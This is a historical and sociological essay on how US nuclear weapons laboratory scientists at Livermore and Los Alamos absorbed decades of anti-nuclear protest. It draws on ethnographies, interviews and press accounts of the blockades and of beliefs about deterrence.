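# How nuclear weapons laboratory scientists interpreted and absorbed protests against their work

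## The laboratories, the protests and the researchers who studied them

The United States designs its nuclear warheads at two laboratories, in Los Alamos, New Mexico, and Livermore, California. Since the early 1960s, opponents have held vigils, marched, prayed at the gates and sat down in the road to keep employees out. The protests peaked at Livermore in June 1982 and June 1983, when police arrested more than a thousand people each time. The blockades held up physicists, engineers, chemists and computer scientists, many of whom believed that their work prevented war. Anthropologists, journalists and oral historians have since tried to find out what these employees thought of the demonstrators, and whether the protests changed anyone's mind. The question has come up again since 2025, as protesters have held blockades and hunger strikes at the offices of companies that train advanced AI.

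Los Alamos, the older laboratory, opened in 1943 and built the bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then responsible for nuclear weapons, added Livermore in 1952 as a competitor, largely at the urging of the physicist Edward Teller. By June 1982 the two had designed every nuclear weapon in the American arsenal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why arms protesters in US turn to civil disobedience*. Livermore designed warheads for the Polaris, Poseidon and Minuteman missiles, as well as the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation. A third laboratory, Sandia, in Albuquerque, engineers the non-nuclear parts. Until 1992 designers tested their designs by exploding devices under the Nevada desert. A moratorium on testing has held since, and the laboratories now maintain the existing warheads through simulation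 and laboratory experiments, a program called stockpile stewardship.

Livermore had about 7,500 employees in 1982. Not all of them were weapons scientists, so a blockade stopped secretaries as well as bomb designers.

Most arguments between the two sides concerned deterrence, the doctrine that nuclear weapons prevent war because an attacker expects devastating retaliation. For deterrence to work, a country needs weapons that would survive a first strike, and its adversary has to believe that they would function and that someone would fire them. By this reasoning, a warhead does its job while sitting in a silo or submarine for decades, and its designer can call it a success only if nobody ever uses it. Jack Kahn, an associate director at Livermore, made the laboratory's case to The Christian Science Monitor during the 1982 blockade, saying that employees and protesters both wanted peace but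 that one had to negotiate "from a point of strength." Critics reply that deterrence has to work every time, through every crisis and false alarm, and that accurate missiles with many warheads tempt each side to shoot first. Democracy Now!'s *Nagasaki Mayor Warns Against Nuclear Weapons as Japan Marks 81 Years Since Atomic Bombing* (2026) quotes the mayor, Shiro Suzuki, calling the theory "extremely risky." Supporters cite the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as proof that deterrence works, while critics attribute it to luck, and the historical record doesn't settle the question.

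### The university as employer

The University of California employed the staff of both laboratories and ran the sites under contract to the federal government. It was the sole manager until 2006 at Los Alamos and 2007 at Livermore, when companies in which it is a partner took over. Warhead designers therefore had the same employer as lecturers at Berkeley, which campaigners saw as an opportunity.

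In 1976 organizers from older peace groups, including the War Resisters League and the American Friends Service Committee, founded the UC Nuclear Weapons Labs Conversion Project. Its members explained in Science for the People's *Challenging the Weapons Labs* (1981) that the arms race seemed remote to most people, and that a nearby laboratory gave them something to act on. The university also had administrators and regents (the members of its governing board) whom activists could confront directly.

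The Project first asked for the conversion of weapons work at both sites to useful, non-polluting work, a public review of the university's relationship with the laboratories, and an independent study of the dangers from plutonium and other radioactive materials. Conversion would have changed the laboratories' work without closing them. The members soon concluded that the university would neither reform the laboratories nor provide a forum for debate, and that the university's name merely lent the work a "mantle of legitimacy." So they also demanded that the university cut all ties with the laboratories. California's governor, Jerry Brown, pressed the regents to do the same, without success. Daniel Ellsberg, the former defense analyst who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, argued that the university provided civilian cover for bomb design and further shielded it from public scrutiny.

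Some critics wanted the university to supervise the laboratories properly rather than cut ties with them. Hardman (2016), in *UC Berkeley*, describes one such group, about a dozen Berkeley professors who kept their colleagues informed of scandals at Livermore between 1986 and 1990.

Members of the Conversion Project told Science for the People that by 1981 they had achieved none of their stated goals, money was pouring into the laboratories under President Reagan, and the people there "may even be feeling cocky at having survived the challenges." The protesters were guessing from outside, but their remark is an early suggestion that pressure might have left laboratory staff more confident than before.

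### Protest at Livermore, 1961 to 2026

Press photographs from 21 December 1961, now in the Oakland Museum of California, show two men and a woman standing in front of the laboratory's wire fence beside a sign for a "Vigil For Life." The museum's other negatives from that day show men and boys carrying placards that described the vigil as "Red" and "Communist inspired." One placard reads "Peace Like Hungary?", a reference to the Soviet invasion of 1956.

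Protests were much larger by the spring of 1979, when the Conversion Project brought about 4,000 people to a rally at the laboratory in a rainstorm. The method changed after activists in Berkeley founded the Livermore Action Group in October 1981. The group specialized in blockades, in which demonstrators sat or stood in an entrance and accepted arrest. According to *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records* (Ets-Hokin, 2022), members formed affinity groups, small circles of friends, neighbors or fellow believers who looked after one another during an action. Each affinity group sent a spokesperson to the council that made the decisions.

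Close to 750 people came to the first of these blockades, on 1 February 1982, and the laboratory's security force arrested more than 100, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ellsberg, others arrested in protest at A-arms lab*. A handful returned on 1 March, and most of them got a week in the county jail, as one recalled in Waging Nonviolence's *Livermore, thirty years on* (2012).

The blockade of 21 June 1982 was the fifth since February and by far the largest. Stallone (1982), in *Blockading the Bombmakers*, a report for the newspaper of an anti-nuclear coalition, describes demonstrators taking to the road in waves. As soon as the police had cleared one line, another formed a little further on, and the officers had to walk over and repeat the formal warning, the photograph and the handcuffing while laboratory workers' cars stood still. Kahn estimated the cost of security that Monday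 at between $500,000 and $1 million, about what the laboratory spent on weapons development in a working day. The authorities reduced the charges to jaywalking to save the county the expense of jury trials, and everyone arrested was free by midnight on Wednesday.

Accounts disagree on how many people the police arrested. Stallone, writing within weeks, reports 1,332 arrests by half past one on the Monday, including 24 juveniles, and 89 more on the Tuesday, for a total of 1,421. Ets-Hokin, who catalogued the group's papers forty years later, gives 1,360 without a breakdown. Excluding the juveniles or the second day does not explain the difference. The police arrested more than 1,300 people by either account, and nearer 1,400 over the two days by Stallone's itemized count. Estimates of the crowd vary more widely, from about 4,000 on the first day (Stallone) to 7,000 over both days (Ets-Hokin).

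The county was less lenient the next year. On 20 June 1983 some 1,000 officers met between 2,500 and 4,000 protesters and arrested 980 adults and 72 juveniles, according to Stallone's *LAG blockades Livermore Lab, sits in at jail* (1983). The district attorney asked for two years' probation in addition to a short jail term or a fine. The protesters objected mainly to the probation, because anyone who broke it by protesting again risked six months in jail. Most of the prisoners refused to leave the circus tents where the county held them, and passed the time with workshops, talent shows and long meetings. The tents alone cost $20,000 a day. After more than a week the district attorney gave in, and the judges agreed to eight days in jail or a $240 fine, with no probation.

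A blockade can also change the people who take part in it. According to the memoir in Waging Nonviolence, one young man told the judge that he had joined the blockade as a lark and that two weeks in the tents had made him an activist.

Fewer people attended in 1983 than in 1982. The organizers feared that a third mass blockade would be a weaker repeat of the first and did not hold one in 1984, and the group dissolved in 1985. The newspaper's staff had already expressed doubts in the issue that carried Stallone's 1983 report. They asked "Who are we convincing, who are we educating," and wondered whether events that depended on television coverage were worth so much effort and jail time. Their editorial does not mention the laboratory's employees.

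Two yearly gatherings outlasted the Livermore Action Group: an interfaith service on Good Friday and a commemoration of the bombing of Hiroshima on or around 6 August. A notice in The Nuclear Resister, a newsletter that follows arrests at such protests, calls a service on 13 April the twentieth annual one. Good Friday fell on that date in 2001, which puts the first service in 1982. Both events have become predictable, and the laboratory's spokesman described the arrests as "routine and peaceful" in The Nuclear Resister's *Livermore lab security arrests 40 in annual Good Friday anti-nuke protest* (2014). Livermore Patch's *42 Demonstrators Arrested During Livermore Lab Protest* (2019) describes a similar scene at the west gate. *Nine people block entrance to Livermore Lab* (Kelley and Yundt, 2025) describes participants lying in the road at the eightieth anniversary of the bombing while others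 drew outlines around their bodies. *On Good Friday, protesters at Livermore Lab urge an end to nuclear weapons* (Bechtel, 2026) reports that worshippers met at the east gate on 3 April 2026. That August, demonstrators joined hands across the road for about half an hour, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *Activists gather at Livermore Lab to demand nuclear abolition* (2026).

| Date | Occasion | Present | Arrested or cited | Source |
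|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2001 | Good Friday | 150 | 62 | The Nuclear Resister |
| 18 April 2003 | Good Friday | 300 | 73 | The Nuclear Resister |
| August 2003 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | over 1,000 | none reported | The Nuclear Resister |
| 18 April 2014 | Good Friday | about 115 | 40 | The Nuclear Resister |
| 6 August 2019 | Hiroshima | just over 100 | 42 | Livermore Patch |
| 6 August 2025 | Hiroshima | around 100 | 9 | Kelley and Yundt |
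| 3 April 2026 | Good Friday | dozens | none reported | Bechtel |
| 6 August 2026 | Hiroshima | no figure | 13 | Tri-Valley CAREs |

Employees driving to work in June 1982 met thousands of people and police from half a dozen agencies, while those in 2026 met a delay at one gate on a date that anyone could look up. Testimony about how the 1982 experience affected employees may therefore be of little help in understanding the effect of the 2026 one.

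The protesters' demands also changed. The Livermore Action Group wanted global nuclear disarmament, the demilitarization of American society and a fairer distribution of wealth. A weapons laboratory could have granted neither of the last two. Tri-Valley CAREs, the local watchdog group that now helps to organize both gatherings, has a narrower program. Its director, Scott Yundt, told the Good Friday crowd in 2026 that nobody must use nuclear weapons again, and that governments should make no new ones and dismantle those they have. He also asked people to speak at public hearings on the production of new plutonium bomb cores, and to support a House resolution calling for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February 2026.

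All these demands concern what governments, the university or society should do, not what individual employees should do. But some protesters did hope to reach the staff. The Nuclear Resister reported that Father Bill O'Donnell, a priest who had grown up in Livermore, told the 2003 Good Friday gathering that many employees would be talking about the protesters that day, and that this would start an inner dialogue about the morality of the work.

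### How researchers gathered the evidence

The fullest study of the people O'Donnell hoped to reach is *Nuclear Rites* (1996), an ethnography by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson. Ethnographers live among a group for a long time, observing and interviewing its members. Gusterson had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco. According to a 1996 MIT News profile, *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, his views began to soften when he debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school and came away impressed. He moved to Livermore three years later, in 1987. He thought the public argument over nuclear weapons needed a cultural perspective and that anthropologists ought to study powerful Western institutions. His activism also gave him a personal reason.

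Secrecy kept Gusterson from watching his subjects at work. Yee (1998) points out in *Nuclear Rites*, a review of his book, that he had to rely on interviews where an anthropologist would normally take part and observe. But he could join in most of the rest of their lives. In a 2008 interview with Helen Caldicott, a physician and anti-nuclear campaigner, he described living for two years in three houses with people who worked at the laboratory. He went to a church every Sunday, trying different ones, joined the laboratory's singles' group and played on its basketball and baseball teams. He also did extensive fieldwork at Los Alamos.

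The great advantage of this method is that two years is long enough for people to stop relying on rehearsed answers. Its weakness is that the sample depends on where the researcher meets people. Gusterson met people through churches and ball teams, which favors churchgoers and people who join groups, and this may partly explain why about three-quarters of his interviewees were active Christians. They were also volunteers, willing to discuss secret work with a foreign academic. He arrived four years after the last mass blockade, so people were describing the events of 1982 and 1983 from memory.

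His politics could have biased the study in either direction. MIT News presented him as a man who had come to view weapons work as "important and honorable," but the sentence it quotes from his book attributes that opinion to the scientist he debated. Gusterson himself was hardly a convert to that view. He told Caldicott that one warhead designer had flatly denied that the United States was under any treaty commitment to end the arms race, which made him so angry that he photocopied the Non-Proliferation Treaty and mailed it to the man. Unusually, readers can check his account against the responses of people he studied, because the book ends with fourteen pages of comments by nine of them, including laboratory workers, local church leaders and activists. Nine people are too few to confirm an account of a workforce of thousands, but they could at least object if it was a caricature.

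Paul Loeb made a different complaint in *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), his review for MIT Technology Review. He thought Gusterson showed how the community silenced its members' qualms but then retreated into theory instead of saying whether the work was right. That is a fair criticism of the book as a moral argument, but it doesn't weaken the book's description of what scientists believed. Loeb's other objection, which bears more directly on the evidence, was that Gusterson relied too much on personal fear to explain the protesters, whereas the activists Loeb had interviewed spoke of the world they would leave behind. If he is right, the book's central comparison between scientists and protesters starts from a thin picture of the protesters.

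Other writers studied weapons scientists by quicker methods. William Broad, a science reporter for *The New York Times*, wrote *Star Warriors* (1985) about young Livermore physicists developing space weapons. Debra Rosenthal interviewed employees of Los Alamos and Sandia for *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990). Broad's book is valuable because it appeared soon after the blockades, but his physicists were a small and unusual group, and a reporter inside a secret laboratory sees only what management lets him see. Rosenthal's interviews extend the evidence to New Mexico and to the engineers at Sandia, but they record the reasons people gave a stranger, which may not be the reasons they acted on. Loeb, who had also written a book about an atomic weapons facility, noticed the same mixture of technical passion and silence about politics in Broad's work, Gusterson's and his own. Their agreement is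 some evidence for this pattern, although all of these writers were outsiders and at least two sympathized with the peace movement.

Oral histories reach further back. The American Institute of Physics has collected them from physicists since the 1960s, and the Voices of the Manhattan Project collection holds interviews with people who worked or grew up at wartime Los Alamos. The protesters are better documented for the early 1980s. The papers that Ets-Hokin catalogued include taped interviews with members, two organizers' journals and evaluations of the 1983 blockade. The historian Barbara Epstein wrote *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991) after going to jail with about a thousand others at Livermore, according to her publisher, the University of California Press. People with security clearances are less likely to leave diaries about their work to public libraries.

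Designers and protesters alike recall these years knowing how things turned out, which can affect their accounts. A designer interviewed in 2005 knew that the Cold War had ended without a nuclear exchange, which makes deterrence look better than it did in 1983. The memoir in Waging Nonviolence credits the anti-nuclear movement of those years with creating the conditions for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a link that is easier to see thirty years later than it would have been during the protests.

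No published survey put the same questions to laboratory staff before and after a protest, so when a scientist says that the blockades hardened her commitment or gave her doubts, there is nothing from 1981 to compare her account with. Other developments in 1982 and 1983 could also have changed opinion at the laboratories, including a national campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, criticism from the churches and rapid growth in weapons budgets. Researchers who recruited interviewees from among current employees missed people who had already quit and people whom the protests had deterred from applying, so their samples lean toward the committed.

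## How recruits came to see weapons design as moral work

Few of the scientists Gusterson interviewed had set out to design nuclear weapons. In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, a 2016 talk, he recalled that when he asked why they had accepted the job after graduate school, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the supercomputers and lasers, and not having to wear a tie. Most also believed that the work was right, and some of them acquired or firmed up that belief after they arrived. Social scientists call it socialization when newcomers take on the beliefs, habits and feelings of the group they join. Many of the employees whom demonstrators met at the gate in 1982 had already been through years of it.

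### Taking the job

Universities paid new physics PhDs badly and expected them to write grant proposals and fight for tenure, while companies gave them less freedom to choose problems. According to MIT News, the weapons laboratories offered good funding without these drawbacks. In *At Peace With The Bomb* (1989), Hugh DeWitt adds high pay, job security, travel to scientific meetings and a generous pension. DeWitt had been a theoretical physicist at Livermore since 1957 and had criticized it publicly since the 1970s, so he had no reason to promote the laboratory. Richard, a young designer in *Nuclear Rites*, complained that a physics graduate could find almost no work outside the military-industrial complex.

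These recruits were not especially aggressive people. A professor who had trained several of them told Gusterson that his kinder, gentler students went to the weapons laboratories and the cut-throat ones became professors.

Some recruits joined the weapons laboratories for political or moral reasons. The first designer Gusterson interviewed had escaped from North Korea as a young man, learned physics in the United States, and wanted to help in the struggle against communism. A designer whom Gusterson calls Sylvia, a Japanese-American whose aunt had suffered radiation sickness after Hiroshima, said she joined out of "a fear of big weapons" and a wish to see for herself what was going on. She thought of her work as protecting children, according to a McMaster University teaching page that retells her case. Donald King, an administrator who quit his laboratory and joined the anti-nuclear movement,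 thought that most employees had come because they needed work and had never given its morality much thought. His account is too sweeping, given these cases. It appears in a passage of *Nuclear Rites* reprinted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group in New Mexico.

Thomas Ramos, the designer whom Gusterson had debated at a high school, took a more typical route, which he described in an oral history interview, *Thomas Ramos* (Zierler, 2021). In 1981 he had offers from Livermore and from Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. Fermilab wanted him to manage other people's experiments, whereas Livermore would let him do his own research. He hesitated because the Livermore job was in the weapons program. Then George Maenchen, a physicist there, sketched on a blackboard a laser that would be powered by a hydrogen bomb. Ramos thought the idea was crazy and asked to join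 the group. He said that a day of January weather in Chicago also helped him decide. He wanted the job for other reasons and saw the weapons as a drawback, yet about three years later he was defending weapons work in public with a conviction that impressed Gusterson.

Paul Brown, another Livermore weapons scientist, describes a similar sequence in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (1989). He writes that he and his colleagues were attracted by both national security and hard physics, and realized only during their assignments that they had also become responsible for weapons that could affect the survival of civilization.

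### Clearance and secrecy

Weapons work required a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's permission to see nuclear secrets, which the government granted after investigating the applicant's life. Yee notes that Gusterson treats this investigation as a rite of passage. People who passed had official confirmation that they belonged to a select and trustworthy group, and they took pride in it. According to MIT Technology Review, the security checks also often led scientists to avoid anything that might look suspect, such as attending a meeting of peace activists. Scientists who stayed away from such meetings were unlikely to hear the case against weapons work from its best advocates.

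Ramos already had an equivalent clearance from the army, so the group leaders at Livermore could explain their physics to him before he chose a group. A recruit without clearance presumably had to take the job before learning what it involved.

After that, secrecy kept scientists from discussing their work at home. One wife found out about her husband's project only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson, and some wives called themselves "science widows." Gusterson blamed the distance he saw in these marriages partly on physicists' temperament, but he thought classification made it much worse. Secrecy also affected professional friendships. Ramos remembers sitting at physics conferences while civilian researchers tried to estimate quantities that Livermore had already measured in its nuclear tests. He knew the answers but couldn't say so, which he found eerie.

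All this tied employees to the laboratory. A designer could talk freely about a failure at work, or celebrate a success, only with colleagues. Someone who wanted to leave might be unable to show a new employer what he had done, which is why Gusterson told MIT News that these scientists had "mortgaged their careers to American national defense."

Secrecy also gave the scientists a ready answer to critics. Young Livermore physicists whom Broad (1984) interviewed for *The New York Times* dismissed their opponents as largely uninformed. Several of those opponents had helped to build the first atomic bombs. Outsiders probably knew little about secret designs, but they didn't need to know them to ask whether an enemy could get round a weapon or whether anyone should build it.

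### The nuclear test

Until testing stopped in 1992, a newcomer learned to design weapons as an apprentice to experienced designers, and the apprenticeship ended when he got a test of his own. As Gusterson described it to Caldicott, designers competed to propose changes that would make existing weapons smaller and lighter or get a bigger explosion from less plutonium. Review committees approved only a few. A designer who won a place on the test schedule worked with a large team of chemists, engineers and machinists, and in the last weeks before the test might put in eighty hours a week and sleep on a cot in the office.

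In Nevada a crew lowered the bomb, which everyone called a "device," into a deep hole with a canister of instruments, and then filled in the hole. The instruments had a tiny fraction of a second to measure the explosion before it vaporized them. The designers watched needles flicker in a control room. Within hours the ground above usually collapsed into a crater, and some designers still visit theirs. According to Gusterson, the United States conducted about eighteen of these tests a year in the late 1980s, at up to $50 million each.

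Scientists described the physics as intoxicating and spoke of a letdown when a test was over. Working together under pressure made teams very close, often to the detriment of their families. Gusterson thinks the tests also changed what people believed, as he told Dreifus in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (2002). A designer predicts how the bomb will behave, sees the prediction come true and concludes, "I'm in control of this." In *Nuclear Rites*, he also calls the test a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence itself, arguing that scientists who had repeatedly controlled the explosion came to feel that governments could control the weapons too.

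The inference is weak, because a successful test shows only that the device works and doesn't show how a president will act in a crisis. But Gusterson is describing a feeling, which he places at "a deep unconscious level," where it is hard to check. He told Dreifus in the same answer that scientists also just like to do experiments.

Rosenthal was less impressed by the designers' culture. In the passages of her book that appear in LASG's *Work Atmosphere*, designers tell her that their culture matters greatly, but none can define it beyond punctuality and responsible work habits. Their cardinal rule was "Don't Slip a Shot," meaning that nobody should delay a test by falling behind. People who couldn't stand the deadlines transferred to other divisions. Scientists elsewhere in the laboratories found bomb design dull, and one, John Manley, thought it about as exciting as designing a new toothbrush.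 Rosenthal concluded that the culture was a "moral fiction." Her conclusion seems hasty, since few people can list their own group's assumptions on request. But her interviews show that designers were a small group and that most laboratory employees never had a test of their own.

The tests also became less frightening after a 1963 treaty moved American testing underground. *Nuclear Rites* compares three scientists who had watched earlier explosions above ground. One called the result spectacular and felt no misgivings. Another was stunned, had a "very heavy feeling" and went on having doubts about his work. The third crouched in terror, urinated in his trousers and eventually gave up weapons work. Three cases are too few to prove much, but later recruits had no chance of a similar experience. None of the young physicists Broad met in 1984 had ever seen a nuclear explosion.

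### Weapons built so that they will never be used

DeWitt knew his colleagues would explain their work by saying, "We work on nuclear weapons so that they will never be used." He thought most of them considered that enough to justify a career. Weiner (2023) describes deterrence as playing the same role in national policy, where it explained why the country needed such destructive weapons. Gusterson asked scientists whether anyone would ever use the weapons they worked on and whether they had nightmares about nuclear war. They answered both questions, "No, of course not."

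As a result, some scientists considered designing nuclear weapons more moral than designing conventional ones. Gusterson met a man who had protested against the Vietnam War in graduate school and finished his degree when physics jobs were scarce. He reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. Another scientist said it would be immoral for him ever to work on conventional weapons. Gusterson was struck that this man felt "morally cleaner" working on something that could destroy a city than he would have felt working on napalm. The ranking makes sense if one grants that nobody will use the bomb. A third scientist was proud of having saved millions of lives by preventing a world war.

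The belief could also turn the improvement of weapons into a duty. Brown contrasts two versions of deterrence. Under "minimum deterrence," a country keeps just enough weapons to devastate an attacker, a number that Robert McNamara, a former defense secretary, put at five hundred at most. Under "dynamic deterrence," which Brown favors, the adversary's forces keep changing, so the United States must keep modernizing its own while it negotiates reductions. A designer who accepts McNamara's version might eventually run out of useful work, whereas Brown's version requires the work to continue indefinitely because stopping would make the world less stable. Brown's version also keeps a weapons laboratory in business, which DeWitt thought explained much of the managers' enthusiasm, though Brown's argument may still be correct.

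Drawing on the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye, Brown himself raises a difficulty with the belief that the weapons would never be used. Deterrence fails if an adversary is sure that nobody will fire the weapons, so designers had to make bombs that would work against real targets while assuring themselves that nobody would ever fire them. A person can consistently make a threat credible and expect never to carry it out. But that leaves some chance of use, and the moral case then depends on how large the chance is, which the answer "Of course not" doesn't address.

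Some observers doubt that people in the nuclear weapons business really hope the weapons won't be used. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists stopped believing it after hearing a general say that turning back from a nuclear mission had been the most disappointing moment of his life. But the general was a user of the weapons, so we can infer little about physicists from his regret. Mercer-Smith, a Los Alamos designer quoted in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, seems more typical of laboratory scientists. He said that nobody had ever used thermonuclear weapons in war because they were so terrible, and he called the arrangement a "Faustian bargain." He was also plainly proud that all three of his tests had succeeded.

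#### Christians and liberals

About three-quarters of Gusterson's interviewees were active Christians, mostly from moderate denominations such as the Catholic, Methodist, Episcopal and Lutheran churches. They saw little conflict between their faith and their work because they were sure the weapons would not be used. Catholics could also point to a 1983 letter on war and peace in which their bishops accepted deterrence conditionally and temporarily.

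MIT News reports that some Christians at Livermore suffered greatly in the 1980s when local churches attacked the laboratory. But according to Yee's summary of the same book, churches in Livermore took a very different position from their national organizations. Most likely, the criticism came from the wider Bay Area and from church leaders, while congregations in the town, which included weapons scientists, were kinder.

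A few evangelical designers troubled Gusterson more than anyone else he met. They thought their work was part of God's plan, foretold in the Book of Revelation, to dissolve the Earth in fire. Their version of the plan required the weapons to be used, so these men didn't need to believe that they never would be.

Most of the scientists Gusterson got to know at Livermore were liberals, though he had expected conservative Republicans. Some had marched for civil rights or against the Vietnam War. Los Alamos was somewhat more Republican. DeWitt, by contrast, says that many of the people in charge had hawkish views and that employees who didn't share those views never reached high positions. Both accounts can be true of a workplace with thousands of staff. A liberal who had opposed the Vietnam War could easily accept weapons work if he believed it would prevent another war.

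### The young physicists who wanted to end the arms race

In January 1984 Broad reported on O Group, a team of about fifty scientists at Livermore, led by the physicist Lowell Wood, who wanted something better than deterrence. Most were in their twenties, and they worked through the night, when the big computers were free. They were trying to channel a nuclear explosion into beams that would destroy missiles in flight. President Reagan had called for such a defense in 1983, in what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars." Peter Hagelstein, who later left the laboratory, contributed much to the group's best-known project, an X-ray laser with a small nuclear bomb at its core.

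Lawrence West, who was 28, told Broad he had come to Livermore with reservations about weapons work but had put them aside. He liked the group from the first day because everyone understood him quickly. By 1984 he was willing to work on weapons full time. When Broad brought up the Pope's appeal to scientists to abandon their "laboratories and factories of death," West replied that he was working on "weapons of life." He pointed out that the X-ray laser's beam could not penetrate the atmosphere, so nobody could use it against a city. Thomas Weaver, who ran the X-ray laser program, was more cautious. He did not think technology alone would be enough, but he expected arms control talks to get nowhere without it.

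West's argument differs from the one DeWitt heard from his colleagues, who said their bombs did good by never going off. An X-ray laser could save people from a missile only by going off. In both arguments, the designer counts the lives his weapon would save and regards the killing as somebody else's intention.

Critics told Broad that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any shield with decoys, and that if even two percent of its warheads got through, about two hundred would explode. Wood answered that an attacker would hesitate longer if it couldn't tell which warheads would get through. When asked whether a failed defense might help bring about the end of the world, West said he could not see how. Many of their colleagues were doubtful, and Brown reports "healthy skepticism" at Livermore about highly effective defenses. Brown found it difficult to refute the claim that building defensive weapons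 is more moral than building offensive ones, but he also cited the Catholic bishops, who held that one must judge the program more by its consequences than by its intentions.

Broad went back for a week that May to gather material for *Star Warriors*. In a passage printed in Interview Magazine's *Reporter William J. Broad spent a week with the scientists*, he describes the group as excited, sometimes arrogant, and fond of black humor. They joked, in the style of a florist's commercial, that Livermore's bombs were the way to "send the very best." The Kirkus Reviews reviewer got the impression of young men absorbed in a game. O Group made up less than 1% of Livermore's employees, and even a senior official there called its members eccentric, but West's case shows how quickly good company and an interesting problem could overcome a recruit's reservations.

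### Rosenthal's interviews

Rosenthal heard more doubt at Los Alamos and Sandia. LASG, a disarmament group, chose the extracts from her book in *Personal Ambivalence*, so they probably exaggerate this doubt, but they are still the best record of employees arguing with themselves.

One engineer in the weapons division at Los Alamos was a conservative Republican and a Christian. When she first arrived, working on something that could kill people worried her a little. She decided that the Russians and the Chinese, who didn't share her ethics, were building bombs at full speed, that badly made bombs would kill people anyway, and that she might as well do the job so that somebody did it right. Then she said, "That's probably a cop-out." When Rosenthal asked whether her work conflicted with her Christian principles, she said it didn't, but that this was perhaps because she didn't think about them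 very deeply.

Other employees were unsure whether they did weapons work. Rosenthal asked people what share of their work concerned weapons. Those in energy research said none, and those who designed bombs or their components said 95 to 100 percent. People between these extremes chose their own measures. Some went by which budget paid for a project, some by whether it was secret, and others by their guess at how their results would be used. One small group at Sandia fired an eighty-foot gun to study how shock waves affect materials. The group's technician thought three-quarters of its time went to weapons work. A 27-year-old with a new doctorate put his own share at about 5 percent. A colleague near retirement objected to the question and said the work was all basic research.

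Some of these answers were probably excuses, but responsibility in a large organization is hard to divide. A Sandia engineer who simulated weapon parts decided that he did weapons work, but said he could make "other people" feel better by mentioning that most of the parts were safety mechanisms. By contrast, a building maintenance supervisor at Los Alamos who had never seen a bomb called himself a weapons worker, because the laboratory existed to design bombs and could not run without him. Another Sandia engineer said that the man who delivered the mail was responsible too.

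Some employees limited how closely they would work on weapons. One young Sandia engineer turned down what he called a dream job when he learned that his research would go into bombs. A physicist named Jerry had felt moral qualms at Los Alamos, where he had to relate his research to weapons to get funding. The qualms troubled him less at Sandia, where managers made that connection for him. He said that designing a bomb would feel "a little too close to pulling the trigger," though intellectually he saw no difference.

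### Denial, silence or a shared frame

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, an opponent of nuclear weapons, saw denial in the scientists' certainty that the weapons would never be used. *The genocidal mentality*, his book with Eric Markusen, uses the term "nuclear numbing" for conditioning that makes nuclear war seem natural and may make it easier to start. Much of what Gusterson observed fits this account. Most of the scientists mentioned the human effects of their bombs only in passing. They spoke of collateral damage and described the weapons in the language of birth, from "Oppenheimer's baby" to the umbilical cords that connect missiles to the outside world. Gusterson wondered whether the scientists used such language to insist that they were on the side of life.

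When he put this to the scientists, they replied that people use birth metaphors for any creative process. They may have been right, and the exchange shows why Lifton's diagnosis is hard to test. If calm is a sign of denial and distress a sign that denial is breaking down, nothing a designer said could count against it. Brown resented being treated as a patient. He quoted Nye's complaint that opponents of deterrence attributed their adversaries' views to "the disease of nuclearism" instead of answering their arguments.

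Gusterson's own experience is also hard to explain with Lifton's idea of numbing. He had bad dreams about nuclear war when he arrived, but they stopped during his years among the scientists. He had built no bombs, so he had no guilt about building them to suppress. Living among people who were at ease with the weapons was apparently enough to end the dreams. If that counts as numbing, the word means little more than getting used to something.

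Rosenthal wrote that the ethics of the work was "never a topic of conversation" at Los Alamos and Sandia, and that when she raised it, people fell back on platitudes about being the good guys. DeWitt also thought that bomb designers were unlikely to suffer pangs of conscience. Brown disagreed, saying that weapons scientists "constantly reason, question, and debate." He cited a series of meetings on the ethics of deterrence that began when Catholic scientists from Livermore approached the Bishop of Oakland. Almost a hundred people, including some outsiders, came to the seventh meeting in December 1988, but the laboratory had more than 8,000 employees. Brown was also addressing a conference on the ethics of military research, where he had good reason to present his colleagues as thoughtful.

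Gusterson asked each scientist whose life history he recorded whether they had thought about the ethics of the job. Over and over they told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about it and their colleagues did not. They could not all have been right about their colleagues. Gusterson concluded that people did think about ethics but that the laboratory gave them no place to do it together. This would explain why Rosenthal could find no conversation about ethics, and how King could work at the laboratory and suppose that hardly anyone cared. Rosenthal's interviews also support his conclusion, since the engineer with her cop-out and Jerry with his trigger had clearly thought about the matter before she asked.

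Gusterson explains that scientists who thought alone so often reached the same answer because the laboratory had taught them the terms in which to think. In *Nuclear Rites* he writes that it shaped their beliefs and vocabulary, and also "their fears, their joys, and their excitements." Brown's paper is a good example of ethical reasoning in those terms. He devotes much of it to honesty in research, and proudly describes how Livermore analysts found fault with every proposed basing scheme for the MX missile while their colleagues were designing its warhead. The analysts showed real independence of mind, but when Brown considers whether anyone should do the work at all, he relies on deterrence and the claim that it has succeeded for 43 years.

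Gusterson's account fits the evidence best, if Rosenthal is right that people did little of this thinking aloud. But it leaves a gap, because the laboratory may have selected believers as well as made them. People who found the work abhorrent didn't apply, and the Vietnam protester seems to have had his argument ready when he took the job. West and the Los Alamos engineer, however, did change after they arrived. Rosenthal's most uneasy interviewees worked at a distance from bomb design, which could mean either that designing bombs creates conviction or that people without conviction avoid designing them. It is hard to tell which, because nobody recorded what recruits believed when they started.

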